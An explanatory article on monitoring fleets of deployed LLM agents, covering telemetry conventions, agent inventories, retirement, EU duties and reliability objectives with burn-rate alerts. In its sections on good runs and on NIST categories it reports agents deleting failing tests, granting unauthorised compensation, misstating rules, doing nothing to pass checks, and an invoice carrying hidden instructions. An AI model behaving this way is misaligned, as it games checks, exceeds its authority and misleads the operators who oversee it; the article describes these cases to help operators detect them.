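# Monitoring fleets of deployed LLM agents: reliability objectives, fallback rates and silent agents

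## What operators of many agents monitor

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. A run is one execution of one task, from the trigger to the final result, and a fleet is all the agents that one organisation has deployed. Fleet monitoring means collecting measurements from those agents while they work, so that a small team can see which have stopped, slowed down or started working badly. Most of its methods come from web services, where engineers have long monitored servers with charts and automatic alarms.

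An imaginary company has 1,000 agents and 50,000 runs a day. Forty busy agents, which answer customers and sort incoming mail, account for 45,000 of those runs. The other 960 share the remaining 5,000, about five each. One of them reads supplier invoices and schedules payments, and another runs once a quarter to assemble a tax filing. Nobody can read 50,000 transcripts a day, so the staff look at metrics, which are numbers computed over many runs, such as the count per hour or the share that ended in an error. A dashboard is a page that charts these metrics. An alert is a message sent to a person when a metric meets a preset condition. To find out what happened in a single run, an engineer opens its trace, a record of every step with its start time, duration and outcome. Each recorded step is a span.

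Fleet-wide averages are nearly useless for monitoring the 960 agents. If 100 of them, a tenth of the fleet, fail on every run, that adds 500 failed runs a day and raises the fleet's failure share by about one percentage point. If the same 100 stop running altogether, the failure share hardly moves, and the daily total drops from 50,000 runs to 49,500, which looks like ordinary variation. The company therefore needs separate metrics for each agent, which requires knowing which agents it has.

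### From a run to an alert

An invoice arrives by email and the invoice agent starts a run. Instrumentation code around the language model records the run and each model call and tool call within it. A collector, which is a separate program, receives these records from many agents, bundles them and sends them to a store, which usually keeps them for a limited time. Every minute, a query reads the store and calculates the share of the agent's runs that failed over the past day. A rule compares this share with a threshold, and if it is too high, a notification service messages the engineer on duty.

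Any of these links can break, and the dashboard then looks different from case to case, though not always different enough.

| Broken link | Typical cause | What the dashboard shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emission | A software update removes the instrumentation | The agent's count drops to zero while the agent goes on working |
| Collector | The program crashes, or overload makes it discard records | After a crash, many agents drop to zero in the same minute; with partial loss, counts shrink and failure shares look normal |
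| Store | The disk fills up | Older hours look fine, recent hours are empty |
| Query | A field in the records changes its name | "No data", or a reassuring 0% failures |
| Rule or notification | The threshold is too high, or the message goes to someone who has left | The chart shows the fault correctly and nobody comes |

Partial loss of traces is often deliberate, because companies keep only a sample to save money. If the collector keeps one trace in ten, an agent with 1,125 runs a day still leaves about 112 traces a day, but the invoice agent leaves only one every two days.

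### Idle, broken or unobserved

A flat line at zero on the invoice agent's chart can mean three things. The agent may be idle because no invoices came in, which requires no action. It may be broken, so that invoices came in but no run started, perhaps because the mailbox password expired. In that case, suppliers go unpaid. Or it may be unobserved, reading and paying invoices as usual while its records don't reach the monitoring system, so nobody is monitoring how it spends the company's money.

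The chart looks the same in all three cases because the store holds no new records in any of them. The failure share is worse than the count, because zero failures out of zero runs is undefined. Depending on its settings, the charting software leaves a gap, repeats the last known value or draws 0%, which looks like perfect health.

Evidence from outside the agent's own records distinguishes an idle agent from a broken or unobserved one. If the mailbox is empty and the payment system logs no payments, the agent is probably idle. Unread invoices and no payments suggest that it is broken. If payments were made under the agent's credentials but the store has no matching runs, the agent is unobserved. The tax agent is harder to classify because it should be silent on almost every day of the quarter.

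### What a record holds

Tools from different vendors can read the same records only if the fields have agreed names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes such names for software in general and has been extending them to language models. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one span for creating an agent and another, `invoke_agent`, for each call to it. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover individual model calls, in which the model either responds or requests a tool.

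The requirement levels in the agent document matter more than the names. An `invoke_agent` span must carry the type of operation and the model provider. The agent's name, identifier and version are required only where they are available or applicable, and an error type only if the operation ended in an error. A span without an agent name is just called `invoke_agent`, which doesn't help an operator tell 1,000 agents apart. The document recommends recording token counts (the amount of text that went into and out of the model) and the name of the model that answered, which operators can compare with the model requested. The text of the conversation is opt-in. That default keeps customers' private data out of the store, but it also means that a record following the defaults contains too little to judge whether the answer was right.

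OpenTelemetry's agent conventions still have the status "Development", although a few fields borrowed from general software, such as the error type, are already stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* are also in Development. Greptime (2026), a database vendor's blog, confirmed in May that the generative-AI conventions still had that status, as did those for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It also lists recent changes: version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and 1.38 added an event for evaluations of output. Version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows and split `invoke_agent` into one form for agents on a remote service and another for agents in the same process as their caller.

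OpenTelemetry has renamed some fields, but it tells existing instrumentation built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names by default and to switch only when an operator sets an environment variable. This keeps old dashboards working, but a company that built its agents over two years may well have both old and new names in one store. A query that filters on only one set of names will then miss part of the fleet without any warning.

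### A successful response and a finished task

A web server's reply to a program includes an HTTP status code, and a code in the 200s means that the server accepted and handled the request. This is a fair proxy for success in an ordinary web shop, because the code behind the page does the same thing every time. An agent may make a dozen such calls in one run. If it is paying an invoice, a 200 from the model provider means that the model produced some text, and a 200 from the payment system means that it accepted a payment, but neither system checks the payment against the invoice.

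*Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), notes that "task completion does not necessarily imply task success" and gives two examples. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is confirmed. The agent cancels first, then finds no free slot. Every tool call can return a success code, since the only fault is the order of the calls. In the second, a reimbursement agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. Each span completes normally, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity.

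Software can also detect an error but fail to pass it on. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, warns in its documentation that tool calls can silently drop their results and that errors in an inner span may never reach the span around it. It advises passing the error status of a failed tool call upward, but does not mention that this can make successful runs look like failures. If an agent hits a timeout, retries and succeeds, a metric that counts every run with an inner error as bad will misclassify that run.

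Operators could ignore status codes and check only the final result, and Wang and colleagues tested something close to this. They ran 32 tasks, in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, three times each and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. Without intervention, the agent reached a correct final state in 25% of runs. A check at the end that triggered a repair raised this to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because a repair at the end cannot undo a change to the wrong customer's order. Monitoring every step and interrupting the run raised that share to 87.5%. The study used a single model, and its detector caught all 72 faulty runs without a false alarm, probably because the planted faults were so clear-cut. The 50% figure transfers better to other settings because it depends only on some actions being irreversible, not on the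 detector.

### The NIST categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) proposes six categories of things to monitor. It is the broadest official attempt at such a classification, and comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was published in March as NIST AI 800-4. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the imaginary company.

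| Category | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of invoices paid correctly |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Runs per hour, missing records |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency for the people who deal with the system | Whether a clerk can understand a case that the agent hands over |
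| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | An invoice with hidden instructions to the agent |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and internal controls | Proof that someone approved the agent's access |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Effects on employment in accounting |

Fleet monitoring falls mainly under the functionality and operational headings. It also involves security when an agent exceeds its authority, and it overlaps slightly with compliance and human factors. Large-scale impacts are a separate subject.

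The categories began as a draft based on 23 papers. The center then held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and followed citations until the literature review reached 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The result describes what people in the field worry about but doesn't test any monitoring method. Operational monitoring took up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the literature, perhaps because people think older tools have already solved it. Attendees also disagreed on the basics. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another complained that every use case computes its metrics by its own logic. That makes a shared monitoring platform hard to build, especially for a company with 1,000 agents.

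### How common such monitoring is

The available figures are self-reported and come from companies that sell monitoring. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) announces a report by its monitoring subsidiary, Splunk, based on an Oxford Economics survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries in February and March. Of these, 87% call monitoring AI a priority, and 56% say they cannot measure indicators such as the quality of a model's responses. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) adds that about half say their tools were not built to monitor AI.

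In the same survey, 58% say they are effective at gaining visibility into hallucinations, or answers the model made up. If the same people answered this question and the one about measuring response quality, at least 14% of them consider themselves effective at spotting made-up answers but cannot measure response quality. "Effective" probably covers anything from systematic grading to occasionally reading a few transcripts. Cisco also reports that 57% spend more on telemetry, the collection of records such as traces, than on the infrastructure it monitors, which partly explains why companies discard traces.

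New Relic, an observability vendor, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that a quarter of organisations run agents in production without monitoring. Another 25% either have not deployed agents or do not plan to monitor them, and the survey combines these two groups in one answer. The often-quoted 44% that monitor agentic systems appears in a summary by the business site Under30CEO, where it describes the wider worldwide group. Among the 278 financial-services respondents, the figure is 38%. If the 44% and the unmonitored quarter do not overlap, slightly more than a third of organisations with agents in production do not monitor them. In finance, 22% run agents without monitoring, and the same calculation gives nearly the same share. Finance's lower monitoring figure may therefore only mean that a smaller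 share of its firms have agents.

Other vendors' figures vary widely, mostly because their surveys asked different questions. Elastic found that 85% planned to monitor their language-model applications but only 8% had finished setting this up. New Relic's 2025 edition reported that use of AI monitoring rose from 42% to 54% in a year. Its 2026 edition reported that 47% monitored AI applications, but the wording had changed, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Fleets of 1,000 agents are far from typical. Dynatrace's *New Global Report Finds Enterprises Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* surveyed 919 leaders already responsible for agent projects. It found that 26% of organisations had 11 or more such projects, and 51% of respondents named the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale as a barrier.

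Operators have trouble with ownership as well as tools. In the Splunk survey, Infosecurity Magazine reports, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for it. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. The engineers see a performance problem, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Unless someone has decided beforehand which team owns the agent, each has a reason to think the other does.

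## Keeping a list of every agent and its owner

A company needs an inventory, a list of its known agents, before it sets reliability objectives and alerts, because an alert rule has to name the agent it monitors. An agent missing from the inventory has no objective or alert, and it doesn't appear in any figure for how much of the fleet the company monitors. The dashboard can show every listed agent as healthy while an unlisted one pays invoices twice.

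Besides a name, each entry needs fields that someone will use later, as in this one for the invoice agent.

| Field | Example entry | Later use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, plus a named engineer | Receives alerts and decides whether to repair or retire the agent |
| Purpose | Read supplier invoices and schedule payments | Defines a good run and shows when the agent does other work |
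| Permissions | Read one mailbox, schedule payments up to €5,000 | Determine the risk tier and reveal actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Risk tier | High | Determines how many runs people review and how fast they respond |
| Expected activity | About five runs a day | Helps to tell an idle agent from a broken one |
| Model and prompt version | Model release, prompt revision 14 | Links a drop in quality to a change in the agent |
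| Review date | 1 March | Prompts the owner to confirm the other fields |
| Retirement date | End of the current accounting contract | Triggers the removal of access |

The entry should also list every identifier the agent has in other systems, such as its account, its key for calling the model and its cost code. The version field goes out of date fastest, so the software that deploys the agent should fill it in.

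A risk tier groups agents by the worst thing a single run could do and by whether anyone could undo it. The high tier might hold agents that can move money, delete data or change access rights. The middle tier might hold agents that can make reversible changes, and the low tier those that can only read harmless data. The tier doesn't depend on how often an agent runs, so the tax agent belongs in the high tier even though it runs only four times a year. The tier should be based on an agent's permissions rather than its stated purpose. For example, an agent meant to summarise customer mail is not low-risk if its account can also send mail.

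### Finding the agents

Some teams forget to register their agents, and others don't know they should, so the company has to search the records of other systems, each of which shows a different part of the fleet. The login system lists the accounts that agents use to reach other software. A model gateway, a program that relays calls to language models, logs the key behind each call. Schedulers list jobs that start at set times, including the tax agent's, which a month of gateway logs could easily miss. Billing records can reveal some of the remaining agents, because if a model provider charges for a key that isn't in the gateway's logs, somebody is calling the model directly.

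An engineer then works out which records belong to the same agent. The invoice agent may be `svc-ap-01` in the login system, a key ending in 7f3c at the gateway and a cost code on the bill. This is easy if whoever created the agent recorded all three identifiers in the inventory. Otherwise the engineer compares times and destinations. A key that becomes active two seconds after the scheduler starts the tax job, and at no other time, almost certainly belongs to the tax agent.

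An operator may have to combine logs even when they all come from a single vendor. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Graph activity logs, which record requests to services such as Microsoft 365, do not separate agents from other callers. An agent with its own identity appears as an application, and an agent with a user account appears as a user. An operator has to join these logs with the sign-in logs to see which callers are agents.

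Once the records match, the company compares its declared agents with those that are running. An undeclared agent that is running needs an entry and an owner. A declared agent with no recent activity may be idle, broken or abandoned, or it may never have run.

If an agent has no owner, the company can look for one among the people who created its credentials, pay its bills or run the systems it reaches. If nobody claims the agent within, say, two weeks, an administrator suspends it. The administrator should disable the agent's identity rather than delete it, because someone may depend on the agent and need it back quickly. If the agent can move money, two weeks is too long to wait, so the administrator should remove that permission before looking for an owner.

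### Shared accounts

This matching works only if each identity belongs to one agent. Suppose three accounting agents log in as `finance-bot` and call the model with the same key. The login system holds one identity, and the gateway shows one stream of calls. If a colleague adds a fourth agent to the account, the comparison finds nothing new. If one of the four then stops, the traffic shrinks but doesn't stop. An agent that works under a clerk's login is even harder to find because its actions look like the clerk's.

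Agents often run under shared accounts or a person's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 43% of their organisations use shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 36% give an agent its own dedicated identity. Respondents could give several answers. The most common, at 52%, was an application or workload identity, which may or may not be unique to one agent. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

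These figures are shares of organisations, so they don't show what fraction of agents the matching would miss. A company with one shared account and 200 dedicated identities counts towards both the 43% and the 36%. Another widely repeated figure, that 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, is also weaker than it sounds. Baron's 68% includes everyone except the 32% who can do so "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator.

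Shared accounts also make the risk tiers less reliable, because every agent on an account has all of the account's permissions. Of Baron's respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and only 18% said that an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions. Giving each agent a separate identity fixes this. Until then, a company can list the shared account as one entry and give it the highest risk tier of any agent that uses it.

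### Estimating the agents on no list

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many agents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a smaller company finds 400 agents in its gateway logs and 300 in its identity system, and 240 of them appear in both. The two lists together hold 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different agents.

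Of the 300 agents in the identity system, 240, or 80%, also appear in the gateway logs. If the gateway sees 80% of all agents, and not just of these 300, then its 400 agents are 80% of the fleet. The fleet is therefore about 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500 agents. In general:

estimated total = (agents on list A × agents on list B) ÷ agents on both

The two lists together contain 460 agents, which leaves about 40 on neither list. The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 482 to 518 agents in total, or 22 to 58 unlisted agents.

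That range is much too narrow, because the method assumes that an agent missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. In practice, the lists miss some of the same agents. An employee who builds an agent inside a subscription service, using the service's own model and a personal login, bypasses both the gateway and the identity system. Suppose the company has 100 such agents besides the 500. The lists still hold 400 and 300 agents, with 240 in common, so the estimated total is still 500, but the true total is 600, with 140 on neither list. When both lists miss agents like these, the estimate of 40 unlisted agents is best read as a minimum.

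Other errors make the estimate too high. If the engineer fails to recognise 20 of the 240 matches, the overlap falls to 220 and the estimate rises to about 545. Agents that stopped running last year but still have an identity also inflate it, so both lists should cover the same period. A third list, such as expense claims for AI subscriptions, that misses different agents from the first two would help more than refining the formula.

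### Coverage

Coverage is the share of known agents that have both a working alert and a named owner. An alert counts as working only if someone has recently set it off on purpose and the message reached the right person. The coverage figure depends heavily on whether one counts agents, runs or risk.

Suppose that the company with 1,000 agents and 50,000 runs a day has covered all 40 busy agents and 260 of the other 960, and that these include 10 of the 50 agents in the high-risk tier.

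| What is counted | Covered | Total | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Runs per day | about 46,350 | 50,000 | 93% |
| High-risk agents | 10 | 50 | 20% |

The 93% is correct but nearly useless for judging safety, because the agents that pay suppliers and file taxes could still have no alerts. Coverage by runs measures how much of the daily work someone would notice going wrong. Reporting the high-risk tier separately is clearer than combining the tiers into one score, which would require an arbitrary weight, such as counting a high-risk agent ten times as much as a low-risk one.

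Coverage also falls when the search for agents improves. If the smaller company has covered 345 of its 460 known agents and then finds the 40 others it had estimated, its coverage drops from 75% to 69%, although it still covers the same 345 agents. A team whose bonus depends on coverage has a reason to stop looking, so the figure should come with the date of the last search and the systems it included.

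### How often companies find unknown agents

Surveys suggest that such searches usually find unknown agents. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, so at least half of the respondents must have both had high confidence and discovered an unknown agent within the year. Token Security, which sells agent-discovery software, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire.

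The respondents reported agents they had discovered, which were therefore no longer unknown, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) wrote in its press release headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. A discovery can be a good sign, because a company that never searches will find nothing. The survey also counts companies rather than agents, so a company with one forgotten script counts the same as a company with 300.

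Knowing where these agents turned up is more useful to an operator. Internal automation or scripting environments were the most common place, at 51%, followed by language-model platforms at 47%. Developer-created workflows and software subscriptions with built-in automation each reached 40%. A gateway and an identity system can both miss an agent inside a subscription, which supports treating the two-list estimate as a minimum.

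Estimates of how many companies keep a proper inventory of their agents vary widely. Enterprise Management Associates, an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% had an automated, centralised inventory process, 18% kept a manual one and 28% had only partial visibility. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) puts the share with a real-time inventory of active agents at 21%. Strata, an identity vendor, paid for that survey, which drew 285 responses in September and October 2025.

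The different wording probably explains much of the gap, because a process can be automated and central yet update only once a week. EMA's respondents also answered later and worked at large firms. EMA treats the manual inventories as unreliable, so it concludes that 47% cannot reliably list all their agents. That seems too strict for small fleets, since one careful person with a spreadsheet can keep track of 20 agents. In the Strata survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 58% of organisations estimated they had between 1 and 100 agents.

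The data-governance vendor AvePoint and Osterman Research asked the question more directly in a survey of 750 enterprise leaders. The trade publication IDM reports that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. This is consistent with the 82%, since a company may believe it can detect such agents and still be surprised by one.

### Two agent registries

A registry is software that holds an inventory and lets people and programs search it. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, made its AWS Agent Registry generally available in five of its regions in August. According to AWS's *Key capabilities*, a team submits a record for an agent or a tool, an administrator approves it, and other developers can then find it. Administrators can also switch on automatic approval. Companies can add custom metadata fields to records, such as a risk tier, and a separate log shows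 who changed the registry and when. If an administrator deprecates a record, developers can no longer find it, but the agent may still be running.

According to AWS, the registry can also automatically detect two types of resource in an organisation's member accounts: AgentCore Runtimes, which run agents, and AgentCore Gateways, which connect them to tools. It finds both existing and new resources, and links each record to its source. Auto-detection doesn't cover an agent on another cloud or an employee's laptop, so somebody has to register it by hand.

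Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own identities in a company's login system and defines two main roles for looking after them. A sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. An owner is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. Every agent identity must have a sponsor from the time it is created, but an owner is optional. Either can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can enable it again.

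Even when every agent must have a sponsor, that sponsor may not pay attention to it. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that user automatically becomes the sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, but each member may leave the alerts to the others. To prevent orphaned agents, Microsoft offers a workflow that automatically transfers sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. The new sponsor may know nothing about the agent, so a transfer should also bring forward the agent's review date.

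### Retiring agents

An agent that nobody needs keeps its permissions until someone removes them. Companies seem to put more effort into setting up agents than into retiring them. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 59% of the 418 respondents to the Token Security survey clearly document what an agent is for and 68% review permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents. Only 19% were highly confident that they retire them fully.

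Abandoned pilots add to the problem. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports from the EMA survey that organisations have paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots (SecurityInfoWatch gives 30%). A pilot exists to find out whether an idea works, so stopping one is not in itself a failure. Cequence's more worrying claim is that "many" of these pilots had real system access and credentials that nobody cleaned up, but it gives no figure.

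Retirement takes several steps because some parts of an agent can keep working after others are shut off. The owner stops whatever triggers the agent's runs, an administrator revokes its credentials, and its inventory entry stays, marked as retired. An alert on any later use of the old identity shows whether the retirement worked. Rencore, which sells governance software for Microsoft's platform, describes one way retirement can fail. Microsoft disables an agent identity after detecting suspicious activity, but the identity can still obtain access tokens if the customer has not also disabled the account.

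Automatically retiring inactive agents can disable agents that run rarely but are still needed. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* from EntraDiff, an independent tracker of Microsoft's documentation, a preview policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. If the tax agent does nothing for the 91 days between its runs on 10 April and 10 July, the policy would disable it one day before the company needs it. The notice at day 60 helps only if the agent has an owner who reads it. Administrators can limit which agents the policy covers, and they can use the expected-activity field to identify which to exempt.

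### Monitoring duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require much of this for agents that count as high-risk systems, a category it defines by use. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the automatic logs under the organisation's control for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use may have both sets of duties.

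The inventory needs a separate field for the legal category, because it can differ from the company's own risk tier. The invoice agent can move money, but paying suppliers is not among the uses the Act lists. An agent that ranks job applications may have no permission to change anything, yet the Act treats filtering applicants as high-risk. If the company normally deletes traces after 30 days, it will need to keep the records that serve as the ranking agent's logs for longer.

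The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

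## Setting a reliability objective for each agent

The inventory lists what each agent is for, but somebody still has to decide how often it may fail. Google's engineers developed the usual method for web services, and Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its Site Reliability Workbook, sets out the terms. The service-level indicator (SLI) is the share of events that were good. Google mostly counts requests, but for an agent the more useful unit is the run:

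indicator = good runs ÷ all runs

The service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a stated period, such as 95% in 28 days. The error budget is the number of bad runs that this target allows:

error budget = (1 − objective) × runs in the period

The burn rate measures how fast the agent is using up its budget:

burn rate = observed failure share ÷ (1 − objective)

Suppose a support agent makes 10,000 runs in 28 days and has an objective of 95%. Its budget is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 bad runs. If 5% of its runs fail, the burn rate is 1 and the budget lasts 28 days. If 20% fail, the burn rate is 4 and the budget lasts 28 ÷ 4 = 7 days. If every run fails, the burn rate is 20 and the budget lasts about 34 hours. The team can also compare incidents by the share of the budget each one uses. For example, a faulty prompt revision that causes 150 bad runs uses 30%.

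Google recommends measuring an objective over a rolling period of four weeks, which always contains the same number of weekends. To set a first target, it measures recent performance and rounds down, so 97.1% becomes an objective of 97%. This target reflects only what the service achieves now, so the product's managers must also agree that it is good enough for users, and the engineers must agree that they can maintain it.

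### What counts as a good run

Deciding which runs count as good is harder than working out the formulas. Five conditions cover most agents, but a useless run can meet any one of them on its own. The limits in this table are invented.

| Condition | Support agent | Coding agent | Nightly report agent | Useless run that meets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | The conversation ends without an error | The agent submits a code change | The report file exists | The agent apologises and stops, or the file has headings but no rows |
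| Verified end state | The order database is as the refund rules require | All tests pass | The totals match the accounting system | The agent refuses a refund without looking up the order, or deletes the failing test |
| Time | Under 10 minutes | Under 2 hours | Before 7 a.m. | The agent gives up after five seconds |
| Cost | Under €0.50 | Under €5 | Under €2 | The agent does nothing, for a cent |
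| No correction by a person | No complaint within 7 days | No reviewer rewrites the change | Nobody reissues the report | The customer gives up, or nobody opens the report |

Completion is the weakest condition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An indicator that checks only for a final answer would count all 26 runs as good.

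Checking the end state is better, but it fails when the agent should change nothing. In τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, one task is to refuse a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a retail figure of 5 of 115 tasks, or 4%.

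An agent can also reach the right end state by breaking the rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a language model as a grader to look for violations in GPT-5 airline runs that had earned full marks. The grader flagged 32 runs, and a closer analysis confirmed violations in 30. In some, the agent offered compensation it had no authority to give, and in others it misstated the cancellation rules. The analysis covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations the grader missed.

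The opposite error is to count a run as good when the agent did the work but never delivered the result. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated business software. Excluding chains that no model could pass, 219 runs of the longest chains failed. In 169 of these (77%), the software ended in the correct state but the agent's answer was wrong, incomplete or missing. Nearly all of the 169 came from two simulated environments, so the percentage won't transfer to other agents. The finding is still a good reason to check both the end state and what the user receives.

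Cost belongs in the definition because an agent can finish a task correctly after hundreds of paid retries. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Khan looked only for overruns, so the incidents show that overruns recur in independently built software but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

A run should count as good only if it meets all the conditions that apply to it. Even then, a support agent that refuses every refund request without reading it will pass whenever refusal was correct and the customer didn't complain. Requiring evidence of work, such as a trace showing that the agent looked up the order before refusing, prevents this. Wan and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the software holds a distinctive value that the agent can get only by making the right call to that software.

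They also test each grader in three ways before using it. A run that does nothing must fail, a reference solution must pass, and a solution with corrupted evidence must fail. An operator can test a definition of a good run the same way in an afternoon. These tests aren't sufficient, because a reviewer who then attacked the finished grader found six ways to make it accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

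Runs are a poor unit for the nightly report agent because it runs only 28 times in the period, so a 95% objective would allow 1.4 failures. Google's indicators for data pipelines instead measure the share of records that are recent enough (freshness), the share with correct values (correctness) and the share of incoming records that the pipeline processed (coverage). If each report has 400 rows, the agent produces 11,200 records in 28 days. Counting records makes partial failures visible, but one failed night still spoils 400 rows, so the records provide less evidence than 11,200 independent ones would. Google also notes that a coverage figure can miss records that a misconfigured pipeline fails to detect.

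Some runs can't be judged right away. For example, if a reviewer has two weeks to correct a code change, yesterday's runs have no final verdict yet. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth*, a post on the practitioner blog tianpan.co, recommends showing such runs in a separate "unknown" state so that nobody mistakes missing verdicts for good ones. Tasks with no known right answer need graders, which have their own problems.

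### Alerts on two time windows

An operator wants to know within the hour if an agent's reliability collapses, but doesn't want to be woken for three bad runs. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends measuring the burn rate over a long and a short window and alerting only when both exceed a threshold. The long window, such as the past hour, shows whether failures have used up enough of the error budget to matter, and the short one, such as the past five minutes, shows whether they are still happening. With the long window alone, an alert could continue for most of an hour after an engineer had fixed the fault.

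| Response | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Share of a 30-day budget spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% |
| Page | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% |
| Ticket | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% |
| Ticket | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% |

A page interrupts the engineer on duty, while a ticket can wait until the next working day. The thresholds follow from the share of the budget that the team is willing to lose before it hears of the problem:

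burn-rate threshold = share of budget × length of period ÷ length of long window

Using 2% of a 30-day error budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. For a 28-day period, the rate is 13.44. Monitoring products have adopted Google's pattern. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives the same paging thresholds for 30 days. OpenSearch's *SLOs* describes a tool that generates two-window alerts for calls to generative AI, with a 99.9% objective over 28 days as its example.

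### A paging threshold that can never fire

The failure share cannot exceed 100%, so the burn rate has a ceiling:

highest possible burn rate = 1 ÷ (1 − objective)

At an objective of 99.9%, the maximum burn rate is 1,000, and a threshold of 14.4 corresponds to 1.44% of requests failing. At 95%, the maximum is 20, and 72% of runs must fail to set off the 14.4 alert. At 90%, the maximum is 10, so the 14.4 alert would not fire even if the agent failed on every run for a week. That alert can never fire for objectives below 1 − 1/14.4, or about 93.1%. By the same calculation, an alert with a threshold of 6 can never fire for objectives below 83.3%.

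Google mentions the problem in a short passage on unusual targets, using 90% as its example, and advises changing the alert settings but doesn't give new ones. Google treats such a low target as a special case, but it may be common for agents, because an agent that succeeds on 92% of its runs cannot meet an objective of 95%. If its owner enters 90% and keeps the standard alerts, the monitoring system will accept a rule that can never fire. Testing the rule with simulated failures would reveal this, because no alert would arrive.

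An example in Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a preview software package for setting objectives for agents, sends an alert at a burn rate of 2 and a page at 10. With the 95% task-success objective from another of its examples, half of all runs would have to fail to trigger the page. With a 90% objective, every run would have to fail, and a rule that requires the burn rate to exceed 10 could never fire.

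The following thresholds are starting values for an objective of 90% over 28 days, derived from the formulas. An operator should adjust them after seeing how often they trigger alerts.

| Response | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Failure share | Share of budget spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 7 | 70% | 1.0% |
| Page | 6 hours | 1 hour | 4 | 40% | 3.6% |
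| Ticket | 24 hours | 4 hours | 2 | 20% | 7.1% |
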